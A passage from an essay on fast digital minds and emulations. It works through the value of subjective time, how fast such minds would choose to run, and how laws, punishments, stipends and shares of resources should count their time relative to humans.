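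With this figure of 0.26 and a cost exponent of 1.5, a digital mind that doubled its budget would have a life worth 1.41 times as much. With 1,000 times the budget, its life would be worth about 30 times as much, which is far less than 1,000 times but still a large gain. However, the figure of 0.26 comes from choices about ordinary human lives, and it may reflect people's dislike of risk more than how good their later years would be.

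A harsher view, which Bostrom calls "full cup", is that a person gains little from living much past 70. At *k* = 1,000, a new emulation would live 70 subjective years in under 26 days, and further spending on speed would be nearly worthless. Bostrom rejects this view because the illness, loneliness and bleak prospects that now tend to come with old age need not accompany a long life in better conditions. Even now, many old people want more time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

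Hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain affect well-being, implies that repetition is fine as long as it stays enjoyable. Human pleasures fade with repetition, and an emulation would inherit this, but Shulman and Bostrom think that designers could weaken boredom and the tolerance that dulls repeated pleasures. Gustafsson and Kosonen are also unworried. They suggest trying new music in response to the example of the philosopher Larry Temkin, who has listened to his favourite rock songs so often that they no longer give him much pleasure.

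A fast mind would have less new human music to hear in each subjective year. During 1,000 subjective years at *k* = 1,000, humans would release only one calendar year's worth of songs. A mind that lived for 1,000 calendar years at human speed would hear a thousand times as many. To hear more, the fast mind would have to write its own music or have other fast minds write it.

How much boredom reduces the value of wealth depends on whether enjoyment keeps falling toward zero or levels off above it. If every subjective century were half as enjoyable as the one before, an endless life would contain no more pleasure than two centuries at the original level. But if enjoyment fell to 1% of that level and stayed there, every further century would add as much pleasure as one year at the original level, and enough centuries would outweigh any shorter life. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept this kind of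 conclusion. They argue that adding barely pleasant years to a life doesn't make it worse, and that spreading the happiness evenly over the longer life, while raising the average slightly, then makes it better. Anyone who finds the result absurd has a reason to doubt that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its years.

On desire-satisfaction theories, an extra subjective year benefits a mind only if it wants something the year can provide. An emulation that wants to learn every living language could benefit from a few more centuries. One that mostly wants its children to be safe would gain little, unless desires gain weight with subjective time, as Bostrom proposes. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds that want only trivial things, such as for there to be at least fourteen stars. Such a mind might have everything it wants within its first second, in which case running faster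 would not benefit it. A designer could also create a mind that always wants new projects, which would benefit greatly from near-linear cost.

Objective-list theories count goods such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, whether or not the person enjoys them. Some of these goods might grow faster than the number of years lived. Shulman and Bostrom cite an account by Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas in which the best achievements come from plans with many layers of smaller plans. A mind with 1,000 years and steady motivation could finish projects too long for an 80-year life. But a fast mind would still wait for anything that happened outside its computer. A biologist at *k* = 1,000 whose experiment took a month would wait 83 subjective years for the result.

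Mathers doubts that minds free of boredom would do well on these theories, at least if a good life needs a balance of different goods. Boredom is one reason people stop what they are doing and turn to something else. A mind that never tired of chess might play for 1,000 years and have no friends. Hedonists could call that an excellent life, but someone who valued balance might prefer an ordinary human one.

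Friendships with slower people would suffer in any case. For a mind at *k* = 1,000, a friend's ten-second pause lasts nearly three hours, an hour's conversation takes about six weeks, and a week apart is 19 years. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship may consist of things like loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history. A fast mind could stay loyal to a human friend, but 1,000 of its subjective years would add only one calendar year to their shared history, and the human would find the fast mind much changed within a day.

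To spend time with its friends, the mind could slow down or they could speed up. If it had ten digital friends and paid for their hardware as well as its own, each subjective year together would cost 11*p* instead of *p*. Its budget would buy an eleventh as many years, but doubling the budget would still double the number of years. Human friends without emulations could not be sped up, however much the mind spent.

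### Losing touch with the original

A person who lived for 1,000 years might forget almost everything about the first century. Some philosophers think people have reason to care about their future selves only to the extent that they share memories and other psychological connections. Gustafsson and Kosonen work out what this would do to the value of a very long simulation. Let *w* be the share of a mind's psychology that survives from one year to the next, and suppose that connections weaken by this factor every year. If all the years are equally good, *N* future years are worth

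*w*(1 − *w*^*N*)/(1 − *w*)

good years to the mind as it is now. However large *N* becomes, the total never exceeds *w*/(1 − *w*).

| Psychology kept each year | Value of 1,000 years | Value of 2,000 years | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 632 | 864 | 999 |
| 99.99% | 952 | 1,813 | 9,999 |

A mind that kept 99% of its psychology would gain almost nothing from having 2,000 years instead of 1,000. Running faster doesn't help, because a mind presumably changes with its experiences rather than with calendar time. At *k* = 1,000, it would change as much in five weeks as it would in a century at human speed.

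Computers could preserve memories better than brains do, but a mind that kept everything would need more and more storage. Gustafsson and Kosonen suspect that later selves would rather use the space for something else. They note that the total could keep growing if life improved fast enough to make up for the weakening connection. On another view, a future self only needs to belong to an unbroken chain of connected selves, so every year would count in full even if the mind had forgotten its beginning.

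An impartial utilitarian can ignore whether the later mind is still the buyer, since someone enjoys the later years either way. People who favour speed because it benefits those who already exist cannot ignore it as easily. If remaining the same person requires strong psychological connections, the mind in year 900 may have so little in common with the one that bought the hardware that its happiness benefits the buyer hardly more than a stranger's would.

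## How fast would digital minds choose to run?

*Scales* puts the top cheap speed at a million times human speed or more. Up to that limit, a subjective year costs an emulation nearly the same at any speed, so price gives it no reason to run faster or slower, apart from a small saving on storage. An employer who needs 1,000 subjective hours of work pays about the same whether an emulation finishes in an hour or in 3.6 seconds. The best speed depends on how much it is worth to have the work done, or the life lived, sooner.

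Hanson treats this as a question of supply and demand, weighing how hardware costs rise with speed against what extra speed is worth in a particular job. *Variations* predicts that the first emulations will run near human speed, and that most will soon move to a common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed (250 to 4,000 times). Even the top of that range is 250 times slower than a million-fold speedup. The estimate is for emulations that compete for work at wages close to the cost of their hardware. A rich emulation that wanted more life might choose differently.

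### Distance and delay

The need to talk to others gives digital minds a reason to run more slowly. A message takes the same clock time to arrive however fast the sender thinks, so the subjective wait is *k* times as long. A call between continents ordinarily has a round-trip delay of 0.1 seconds, which humans barely notice. At *k* = 1,000 that delay lasts 100 subjective seconds, and at *k* = 1,000,000 it lasts about 28 subjective hours.

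According to *The Age of Em*, emulations at *k* = 1,000 need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. This figure follows from the speed of light if they can tolerate a delay of about 0.1 subjective seconds, roughly a human reaction time. They then have 0.1 milliseconds of clock time for a round trip, in which light covers 30 kilometres. For other speeds,

greatest distance = 15,000 km / *k*

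| Speedup *k* | Subjective length of a 0.1-second round trip | Greatest distance for easy conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 15,000 km |
| 250 | 25 seconds | 60 km |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 15 km |
| 4,000 | nearly 7 minutes | 3.75 km |
| 1,000,000 | about 28 hours | 15 m |

Real networks would do worse, since Sandberg notes that signals in optical fibre travel at only about 70% of the speed of light.

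An emulation that doubles its speed halves this distance, so it has a quarter of the area in which to find colleagues. To keep the same number of people within reach, it has to live somewhere denser. Hanson therefore expects fast emulations to pay high rents for space near city centres, while slower ones live further out. He expects the very fastest to often live at the edges too, presumably because even the centre is too wide for them to talk across. *Variations* also suggests that typical speeds may slowly fall as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

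Colleagues also have to run at similar speeds because, as Sandberg puts it, the slowest participant sets the overall speed of any interaction. An emulation at *k* = 1,300 gains little from its extra speed if everyone it works with runs at 1,000. Hanson expects emulations to settle on a few standard speeds about a factor of eight apart, perhaps 125, 1,000 and 8,000. A slower emulation could move to faster hardware for a meeting and then move back.

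Rapid economic growth would push emulations to run faster. Hanson thinks that an economy of emulations might double in size every few weeks. If it doubled every three weeks, a worker at *k* = 1,000 would live through 57 years per doubling, long enough for a career. At *k* = 100, the economy would double every six subjective years, and *The Age of Em* warns that emulations slower than about *k* = 1,000 would see their jobs change before their careers ended. Employers would also want to speed up any project that would take much of a doubling time, or that a rival might finish first.

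An emulation can run faster when it rests than when it works. Suppose it works for 12 subjective hours a day and spends the other 12 on sleep and leisure, all at *k* = 1,000. It is then off work for 43 of every 86 seconds. If it rests at *k* = 8,000 instead, each break takes about five seconds and it spends 89% of calendar time at work. It still gets a full night's sleep in subjective time, and the sleep costs about the same.

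### Slow bodies and dim light

An emulation that controls a machine gains little from thinking much faster than the machine can move. Hanson points out that a human limb naturally swings back and forth in a fraction of a second, which is about as long as a human takes to react. Faster reactions would sometimes help, but not enough to justify the extra resources they would need.

Sandberg describes the same problem for any fast controller. Let *L* be the size of an actuator, such as a robot arm, *v* the speed of the signals to and from it, and *K* its sluggishness, meaning the time it takes to respond per metre of length. At a processor frequency *f*, the number of processor cycles between a command and the news that the actuator has responded is

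cycles = (2/*v* + *K*) × *L* × *f*

(Sandberg's formula divides by *f*, which must be a slip, since a faster clock completes more cycles in the same delay.) For a large arm, nearly all the delay comes from *K*. If a one-metre arm takes 0.1 seconds to respond, a mind at *k* = 1,000 waits 100 subjective seconds for every movement. An arm one millimetre long would respond in 0.1 milliseconds, so the same mind would wait 0.1 subjective seconds. This is why Hanson gives an emulation at *k* = 1,000 a body about a millimetre tall. In such a body, gravity would seem weaker and winds stronger.

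Fast senses have a different problem because less light or sound arrives during each sample. A sensor that receives energy at a rate *I* and takes *f* samples a second collects only *I*/*f* per sample. Suppose one point of a camera image collects 10,000 photons per frame at human speed. The photon count varies randomly by about its square root, so the noise is 1% of the signal. A camera that takes frames 1,000 times as often collects ten photons in each, and the noise rises to 32%. At a million times as often, 99 frames in 100 contain no photons at that point. The emulation that watched a mug fall at *k* = 1,000 would have needed very bright lights or a camera that blurred many frames together.

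These limits don't apply in virtual reality, where most of Hanson's emulations work. But even a mind that only makes decisions may have to wait for evidence. Sandberg argues that once computing is fast, waiting for information is likely to slow decisions more than thinking does.

### Fast bosses

Managers and programmers have more reason to run fast, because their work is hard to divide. Two emulations can do two related tasks and meet occasionally to coordinate, or one emulation at twice the speed can do both. The single emulation will probably be less skilled at one of the tasks and will lose time switching between them, but it doesn't have to explain either task to another worker. Hanson thinks this makes it tempting to give a large, intricate program to one very fast programmer, or the top thousand management jobs in a big organization to one very fast boss.

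In one of Hanson's examples, a firm has 256 workers and 64 line managers running at ordinary speed, under a single boss who runs 21 times as fast. If every manager ran at ordinary speed and could supervise four people, the firm would need 16 managers above the line managers, four above those and one at the top. The fast boss has as much subjective time as those 21 managers combined.

A reader of the proposal asked why the workers should be slow. Sixteen workers, four line managers and a boss, all running at 16 times ordinary speed, would do the same work in the same time, and the firm would have far fewer minds to store. At the illustrative prices of $100 a year for storage and $900 for processing at human speed, the firm would save a noticeable amount.

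| | Slow staff, fast boss | Everyone fast |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 256 at *k* = 1 | 16 at *k* = 16 |
| Line managers | 64 at *k* = 1 | 4 at *k* = 16 |
| Boss | 1 at *k* = 21 | 1 at *k* = 16 |
| Storage per year | $32,100 | $2,100 |
| Processing per year | $306,900 | $302,400 |
| Total | $339,000 | $304,500 |

Hanson replied that faster emulations must be closer together to talk naturally and so take up more expensive land, which is why they don't want to be faster than the tasks they have to coordinate with. The reader doubted this, because a fast emulation on cheap land would still have millions of others near enough to talk to, and could slow down to talk occasionally with someone far away. Hanson answered that each task requires talking to particular people, and that most tasks need doing at a particular time, with only minor rewards for finishing much sooner.

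Others in the discussion suggested that a firm may need 256 different skills. For example, a company translating a book into 256 languages can't replace its translators with 16 faster ones who each know only one language.

The reader's objection is strong at human speed but weaker at the speeds Hanson expects. If "ordinary speed" in the example means *k* = 1,000, processing costs about $300 million a year, and the $30,000 saved on storage is about a ten-thousandth of that. Small advantages of having more minds, such as a wider range of skills, could then outweigh the saving. Hanson's reply explains why one worker wouldn't run faster than the rest of the team, but it doesn't rule out a whole team in one building speeding up together and still talking easily. At *k* = 1,000,000, a mind could talk easily to others within 15 metres. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 14,000 cubic metres,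 so if each mind and its cooling took up one cubic metre, someone at the centre could talk easily to thousands of others. Such a team would stay slower only if it depended on people or machines outside the building, or if nobody would pay for quicker results.

Competition could also make emulations run faster than is good for them as a group. An emulation that thinks faster than its opponent in a negotiation may get a better deal, partly at the opponent's expense, which gives the opponent a reason to speed up too. *The Age of Em* lists overly fast emulations among the likely market failures. Sandberg expects speeds to settle where the cost of going faster cancels the gain, except in winner-take-all contests. There, an emulation can profit by exceeding the efficient speed long enough to drive out slower competitors. Stock trading already has contests of this kind, and Sandberg cites claims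 that being one millisecond faster is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars.

### The slowest minds

Slow emulations have their uses too. One that has retired on a small income, or that wants to see the distant future, can reduce its bill by slowing down. On the cost model of *m* + *hk*, storage costs the same at every speed, so slowing down stops helping once storage makes up most of the bill. The two costs are equal at

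*k* = *m*/*h*

With *m* at $100 and *h* at $900, that is a ninth of human speed.

| Speedup *k* | Cost per calendar year | Cost per subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1/9 | $200 | $1,800 |
| 1/18 | $150 | $2,700 |
| 1/90 | $110 | $9,900 |
| 1/900 | $101 | $90,900 |

A digital mind that slows from human speed to a ninth of it saves $800 a year. Slowing by another factor of 100 saves only $99 more a year and makes each subjective year cost about 50 times as much.

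Hanson used this reasoning to estimate the speed of the slowest emulations, as Grace recounts for the research group AI Impacts. He combined AI Impacts' rough figures for a brain's memory and computing with the relative prices of the two. Those prices had fallen at roughly similar rates, so he used their current ratio as a guide to the ratio several decades ahead. His middle estimate was a ten-billionth of human speed, within a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth.

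Grace illustrates these speeds with a mind that has been running since the beginning of the universe, 13.8 billion years ago. It would have experienced about an hour at the lowest estimate and about a year at the middle one. Grace gives a thousand years for the highest estimate, but that estimate is a millionth of human speed, which works out to nearly 14,000 years.

The range covers a factor of 100 million, and other assumptions give answers far outside it. The supercomputer El Capitan could hold only eight minds, but on the lowest estimate of a brain's computing needs it could process 1,740 at human speed. If memory accounts for half of the machine's price, the break-even speed, at which a mind's storage and processing cost the same, is about *k* = 220, so human speed would be wastefully slow. If a brain needs 10¹⁸ operations per second and no more memory, the break-even speed falls to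 about a fifth of human speed. It would fall further if a slow mind kept most of its synapses on cheap disks, which it could do because it would seldom need to read them.

One reader told Hanson that the ratio of processing to memory in real computers has not stayed constant. Hanson agreed that a changing ratio would make the lowest sensible speed harder to estimate, but said such a speed would still exist.

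A very slow retirement is cheap, but the retired mind may experience very little of it. Hanson suggests that the era of emulations might last only a year or two before something else replaces it. In two calendar years, a mind running at a millionth of human speed would experience about one minute. At a ten-billionth, it would experience six milliseconds, less time than a neuron usually takes to react. Such a mind would in effect jump to whatever came next, if whoever was then in charge kept it running.

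### Running now or later

An emulation that lives on savings also has to decide when to run. If it had $1 million and a subjective year cost $1,000, it could spend everything on living 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. But if its savings earned 5% a year after inflation, it could run at *k* = 50 on the interest alone. After 20 calendar years it would have lived the same 1,000 subjective years and still have its $1 million, adjusted for inflation.

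It could also pause and let the interest build up. At 5% its savings would double in about 14 years, and to the emulation the pause would seem to take no time. It would resume with $2 million, enough for 2,000 subjective years. If the price of a subjective year had halved in the meantime, it could buy 4,000.

Astronomers worked out a similar rule for long calculations. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, written by Gottbrath and colleagues in 1999, assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take *N* months on a computer bought today then takes

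*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18)

months if the buyer first waits *s* months. Waiting brings the finish closer whenever *N* is above 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. *Computational Asteroseismology* sums up the advice as not starting anything longer than 26 months on present technology.

The formula gives odd results when applied to an emulation. Suppose an emulation can afford one computer, which today would run it at human speed, and wants to complete an 80-year life as soon as possible. It should wait nearly eight years and buy a machine 37 times as fast. It would then live all 80 subjective years in 26 months and finish within ten years of today. This result depends on buying a single machine. If the emulation rented hardware for a fixed sum each year and upgraded continuously, it could start at once and finish in just under eight years. A renter gains by waiting only if it can save the unspent money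 and buy more computing later. Prices may also fall more slowly than Gottbrath and colleagues assumed, especially once computers are reversible.

The longest proposed wait is for the universe to cool. Landauer's minimum heat for erasing a bit is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase more bits in a colder place. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate that a civilization could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing if it slept until the far future. They suggest that this might explain why nobody has seen aliens. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) rejects the calculation because a civilization can already dispose of its waste entropy in nearby matter that has not reached its maximum entropy, and gains nothing by waiting for the universe to cool before doing so.

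Even over ordinary periods, the case for waiting proves too much. If savings double every 14 years, then after each doubling there is the same reason to wait for the next, and an emulation that always followed this reasoning would never run. What stops it in practice is the chance of losing everything first. Someone might destroy the archive, a government might seize the savings, or the company that promised to restart the emulation might fail. Let *g* be the yearly growth rate of the savings, *d* the rate at which the price of a subjective year falls, and *r* the yearly risk of total loss. An emulation that starts with savings *S* and a price *p*, and waits *t* years, can expect

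(*S*/*p*) × e^((*g* + *d* − *r*)*t*)

subjective years. Waiting raises this number only while *g* + *d* is greater than *r*. For a single doubling, the emulation needs a better than even chance of being restarted. If extra years are worth less to it than earlier ones, at the rate in Bostrom's model of life extension, it needs a chance of more than 60%. With a risk of 5% a year, it would have only a 48% chance of surviving 14 years, so it should run now.

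Impatience matters less for emulations than for humans, because an emulation can pause instead of living through the wait. An emulation that discounts the future only by its own subjective time loses nothing by pausing. One that discounts by calendar time should also subtract its discount rate from *g* + *d*, and may prefer to start at once.

A digital mind's friends are a stronger reason for it not to wait. If they keep running at *k* = 1,000 while it pauses for 14 years, they live through 14,000 years and may hardly remember it. If it instead lives on interest at *k* = 50, the gap is smaller, but its friends still live 20 years for each of its own. A group of friends could avoid this by pausing together if they all trusted whoever was supposed to wake them.

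## How should laws and claims on resources count time?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a court that sentences a fast upload to four years in prison. The law has never had to specify whether a sentence is measured in calendar or subjective years, because for humans it makes no difference. At *k* = 1,000, four calendar years would last the upload 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would pass in about 35 hours of calendar time.

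### Prison sentences

The right measure depends partly on the purpose of the punishment. Retributivists want punishment to be proportional to the crime, so they have to decide how to measure its severity. On the wall-clock view, an upload suffers as much in four calendar years as an equally unhappy human does, even though the upload experiences them as 4,000 years. On the subjective-time view, the 35-hour sentence matches the human's four years. But prisoners also miss part of their lives outside. A human who serves four years misses four years of a child's growing up, while an upload with a human child would miss only a day and a half during the 35-hour sentence.

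A prison sentence meant to protect the public should be measured by how long it keeps potential victims safe. Thirty-five hours in prison would protect humans for only a day and a half. A court could protect them for longer by pausing the upload for four calendar years, which the upload would not experience. How long rehabilitation takes presumably depends on the prisoner's subjective time.

Running the upload at human speed for four years would make its subjective time match calendar time. But this would be a harsh sentence if the upload's friends stayed at *k* = 1,000, since they would live through 4,000 years before its release.

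Roache, in *Enhanced punishment*, considers lengthening a criminal's sentence by uploading them and running the upload a million times faster than a brain, so that it would serve 1,000 years in eight and a half hours. Roache does not advocate this, and doubts that anyone will settle whether the upload would be the criminal or just a copy. Roache expects it to cost taxpayers much less than keeping a human alive in prison for 1,000 years. If the cost of running an upload rises nearly in proportion to its speed, though, the saving would not come from speed. At the illustrative price of about $900 per subjective year, the sentence would cost about $900,000 whether it took eight and a half hours or a decade.

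Davies (2014), in *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, replies that 1,000 years of virtual hard labour would do enough psychological damage to count as torture, though Davies admits having no principle that separates torture from severe but fair punishment. Davies also objects to drugs that would make a sentence feel longer, because prisoners who thought much faster than the world around them would be isolated with their thoughts. An upload at *k* = 1,000 would have the same problem in a prison that kept ordinary hours, where it would wait nearly three subjective years between daily visits. A court that measured sentences in subjective time would therefore have to schedule visits and appeals in subjective time too.

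In a comment on Davies's post, Sandberg calls rehabilitation and incapacitation far more plausible reasons for punishment than retribution, and points out that neither benefits from extra suffering. On that view, a court's only reason to speed a prisoner up would be to finish rehabilitation sooner.

### Whose pain is more urgent?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also ask whether it is more urgent to relieve a fast AI's pain than a human's. Suppose both are in equally intense pain and a doctor needs ten minutes to treat each. If the doctor treats the human first, a mind at *k* = 1,000 waits an extra 10,000 subjective minutes, or nearly a week. If the fast mind goes first, the human waits an extra ten minutes. The fast mind should clearly go first on the subjective-time view, but the order makes no difference on the wall-clock view.

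The doctor might avoid the choice by pausing the fast mind, treating the human and then coming back. How long each pain would last without treatment also matters. At *k* = 1,000, a headache that lasts one subjective hour is over in 3.6 seconds, before a human doctor could treat it, while a human's hour-long headache leaves plenty of time to help. Fast minds would need automatic pain relief, or doctors as fast as they are.

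### Contracts, elections and delays

Many other legal periods would become ambiguous in the same way.

| Legal period | If the law uses the calendar, a mind at *k* = 1,000 experiences | If the law uses that mind's subjective time, the calendar shows |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day cooling-off period | 82 years | 43 minutes |
| Four-year term of office | 4,000 years | 35 hours |
| 25-year mortgage | 25,000 years | 9 days |

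One sensible approach is to measure a legal period by the clock of whoever it is meant to protect. A cooling-off period gives a buyer time to think, so 43 minutes could be enough for a fast buyer. But a human tenant needs the full month's notice to find another home, however fast the landlord is.

Elections are harder because fast and slow citizens may share a government. At *k* = 1,000, humans would have to vote nearly five times a week if terms lasted four subjective years, while fast citizens would live under each government for 4,000 subjective years if terms lasted four calendar years.

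Sandberg points out that many human institutions have layers that change at different speeds, with slow constitutions underneath faster laws, policies, norms and fashions. This helps people observe and control what is happening, but control breaks down if the layers become disconnected. Sandberg suggests that this contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators did not understand how financial instruments were changing. Fast citizens would put a similar strain on a constitution that humans could amend only once a decade, since citizens running at *k* = 1,000 would experience 10,000 years between amendments.

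Humans could also lose their property if politics sped up. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) considers what would happen if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept occurring at their historical rate, but in the subjective time of digital minds. If one occurred every subjective century, then at *k* = 1,000 there would be one about every five weeks, or 800 in an 80-year human life. Someone with a 99% chance of keeping their property through each would have about a 0.03% chance of keeping it for life.

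Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require extremely stable peace and economic protections. They suggest that AI could help provide these through "treaty bots", systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. They also warn that the same technology could permanently enforce tyranny.

### Counting speed twice

Someone who compares a fast mind's pain with a human's can account for speed in either the length of the pain or its moral weight. At *k* = 1,000, one clock minute of pain could count as 1,000 subjective minutes of ordinary weight, or as one minute with 1,000 times the ordinary weight. Either method makes it count 1,000 times as much as a human's minute of pain, but using both counts speed twice and makes it count 1,000,000 times as much.

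This mistake is easy to make when one person calculates the weights and another applies them. A charity that gave songbirds extra weight for the faster experience described in Rethink Priorities' *The Subjective Experience of Time* would have to measure the length of their pain in clock time. If flicker-fusion rates did measure subjective time, the pied flycatcher would get a factor of 2.4. If the charity also converted the length of the bird's pain into subjective time, it would multiply by 2.4 twice, for a total factor of about 5.8.

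The same error can occur in comparisons of whole lives. A mind that lives for 80 subjective years at *k* = 1,000 exists for about 29 days. It has 1,000 times as much experience per day as a human but lives a thousandth as many days, so its life contains the same amount of experience as an 80-year human life. Its speed is no reason to multiply that total by 1,000.

Moral status is a separate matter. Shulman and Bostrom use "super-patient" for a being with superhuman moral status, whose interests count for more than a human's even when they are no stronger. They cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who thinks status comes in degrees and depends on psychological capacities and potential. On such a view, one could give a mind double weight for its richer psychology and then add up its subjective minutes without counting anything twice. But speed alone doesn't make a mind's psychology richer, so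 it shouldn't raise the mind's status.

### Equal stipends and equal benefits

Suppose a government has $40,000 a year to support one human and one digital mind. The human needs $20,000 to live for a year, and the digital mind needs $1,000 for each subjective year. The government could divide the money according to several rules.

| Rule | Human | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Same stipend for each | $20,000, 1 year | $20,000, 20 subjective years |
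| Most subjective years in total | nothing | $40,000, 40 subjective years |
| Same number of subjective years for each | $20,000, 1 year | $1,000, 1 subjective year |
| Most calendar years of life in total | $20,000, 1 year | $1,000 or less, 1 calendar year |

The last two rules leave about $19,000 for other things. Under the last rule, the digital mind could get by on less than $1,000 by running more slowly.

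Shulman and Bostrom discuss the second rule, under which equal benefits matter equally whoever receives them. They warn that it would direct payments to digital minds with low living costs, because the government would give a digital mind another year rather than a human another day. Their warning depends on counting subjective time. If only calendar time counted, a single digital mind would have no claim to money for extra speed, although a government could still support many slow minds for the cost of supporting one human.

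Digital minds can copy themselves, so even equal stipends, which seem safer for humans, could leave humans with too little to live on. A fund of $20 million could pay 1,000 humans $20,000 each. If 19,000 digital minds joined, everyone would get $1,000, enough for a subjective year of digital life but only 18 days of human life.

Even if every mind receives an equal stipend, the law must specify whether it is paid per subjective year or per calendar year. A payment of $20,000 per subjective year would give a mind at *k* = 1,000 $20 million per calendar year, and it could collect more by running faster. A fixed payment per calendar year removes that incentive but still rewards copying. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the law could require anyone who creates a new mind to post a bond for its support, or could ration permits to create minds. They think such rules need not discriminate against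 digital minds, because societies would presumably restrict human reproduction too if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

### May humans favour humans?

A simple utilitarian would give everything to the super-beneficiaries, the beings most efficient at turning resources into well-being, and let humanity die out once it stopped being useful. Shulman and Bostrom note that many ethical theories reject this. Some hold that giving away everything you own is admirable but not required, and that taking other people's possessions is wrong.

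Humans might also claim a right to favour their own community, as states do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. But digital minds could belong to the same community, and someone who works every day with a digital adviser may have closer ties to it than to a human on the other side of the world. Another defence draws on contractarian theories, which treat moral rules as terms that people with different amounts of power could agree to. On these theories, humans might be entitled to most of the resources if they held most of the power, but the same argument would favour digital minds once they became more powerful.

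The main argument against favouring humans is that people once used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other human groups. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one is made of silicon and the other of carbon. However, Bostrom and Shulman point out that equal status does not require equal treatment when interests differ. A hospital may give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient because that patient will benefit more. For the same reason, a fast mind could have a stronger claim to quick pain relief without having higher status.

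Never creating super-beneficiaries might avoid these conflicts. Shulman and Bostrom attribute an argument of this kind to the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who opposes creating "posthumans" whose claims could override those of humans. Such a policy would also need a speed limit, because even if creating new minds were banned, an ordinary emulation could experience far more subjective time per calendar year by renting more hardware.

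### Three ways to divide the future

Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans could satisfy both sides almost completely. To a utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as desirable as humans getting everything, because digital minds could make total wealth enormously larger than it is today.

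Their 90% figure depends on how quickly humans run out of uses for wealth. Suppose that human well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth and that we measure gains from today's level. If total wealth grew a trillionfold, a 0.01% share would be 100 million times today's wealth and would provide two thirds of the gain from having everything. It would provide 90% of that gain only if total wealth grew by a factor of 10⁴⁰. But if human well-being levels off at some point, much less growth would be enough.

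Even with two thirds of the gain, humans would do better from the compromise than from a coin toss between the two extremes, which would give them half on average. A utilitarian would also much prefer a certain 99.99% to a coin toss.

Bostrom and Shulman later proposed several minimum shares, and consider the larger ones harder to justify. One would give each person a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, or 0.0008% in total for eight billion people. They also mention a share of about 10% for humanity as a whole, a thousand times its share in the compromise. They add that utilitarians of this kind don't mind when or where well-being occurs, so the utilitarians' share could consist mostly of distant galaxies.

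Making such an agreement last would be harder. Super-beneficiaries that already held 99.99% might have both the power to take the rest and a moral argument for doing so. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the agreement, but they question whether it is acceptable to design minds to consent. At *k* = 1,000, those minds would also have to keep wanting to uphold it for 1,000 subjective years in every calendar year.

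### When the fast leave the slow behind

Humans could lose influence even if they kept a generous share of the wealth. Sandberg worries that fast systems will deal mainly with other fast systems, because waiting for humans slows them down. Organizations already bypass people who are slow to reply, and engineers design software to minimize requests to its slowest parts. A committee of minds at *k* = 1,000 would wait nearly three subjective years for a human member who took a day to respond, so it would have a strong incentive to decide without that member.

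Those who can't afford speed may then fall further behind, because being fast makes it easier to earn the money to pay for it. Competition can also favour speed over accuracy. In 2013 oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War, which had taken place 40 years earlier. Sandberg notes that checking such a signal takes too long when rivals are already trading on it, and that once prices start to move, acting only on the truth can be irrational.

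Oversight also has trouble keeping up. A human inspector who audited a community at *k* = 1,000 once a year would visit once every 1,000 of the community's subjective years. Automatic controls can react faster, but they detect only the problems their designers anticipated. Stock exchanges, for example, have circuit breakers that halt trading after certain price movements, and Sandberg warns that these may create a false sense of security.

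Bostrom and Shulman propose digital inspectors that could examine private computers, report any crimes and forget everything else they saw. Such inspectors could run as fast as the minds they monitored, but humans would have to trust them.

Governments can also slow some activities down. Sandberg mentions mandatory delays on stock markets as a defence against high-speed trading. A one-second delay would barely affect a human trader but would last about 17 subjective minutes for a digital trader at *k* = 1,000. It would remove much of the advantage of speed in that market without limiting how much subjective time anyone could have elsewhere.

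### Acting without knowing the right measure

Lawmakers may have to choose before philosophers agree on how to count time. One common approach is to weight each answer by its probability. If *c* is someone's credence in the subjective-time view and the rest of their credence goes to the wall-clock view, one clock minute of pain at speedup *k* counts as

expected value = *c* × *k* + (1 − *c*) × 1

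minutes of equally intense human pain. With 10% credence and *k* = 1,000, this is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9.

| Credence in subjective time | *k* = 1,000 | *k* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 2 | about 1,001 |
| 10% | 100.9 | about 100,001 |
| 30% | 300.7 | about 300,001 |
| 70% | 700.3 | about 700,000 |

*Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* concludes that people should give fast digital minds significantly less weight. Mogensen's range of 10% to 30% concerns animals, but it shows how much such doubts could matter here. If one's credence falls from 70% to 10%, a fast mind's pain counts about a seventh as much as before, which is still about 100 times as much as a human's.

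One reason to distrust this calculation is that large numbers can overwhelm small probabilities. At *k* = 1,000,000, even someone who was 99.9% sure of the wall-clock view would have to count the fast mind's pain about 1,000 times as much as a human's. Shulman and Bostrom note that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would similarly require people to spend all their resources on creating super-beneficiaries, even if they thought this was probably not the best use of them. They find it more plausible to reserve something for existing humans.

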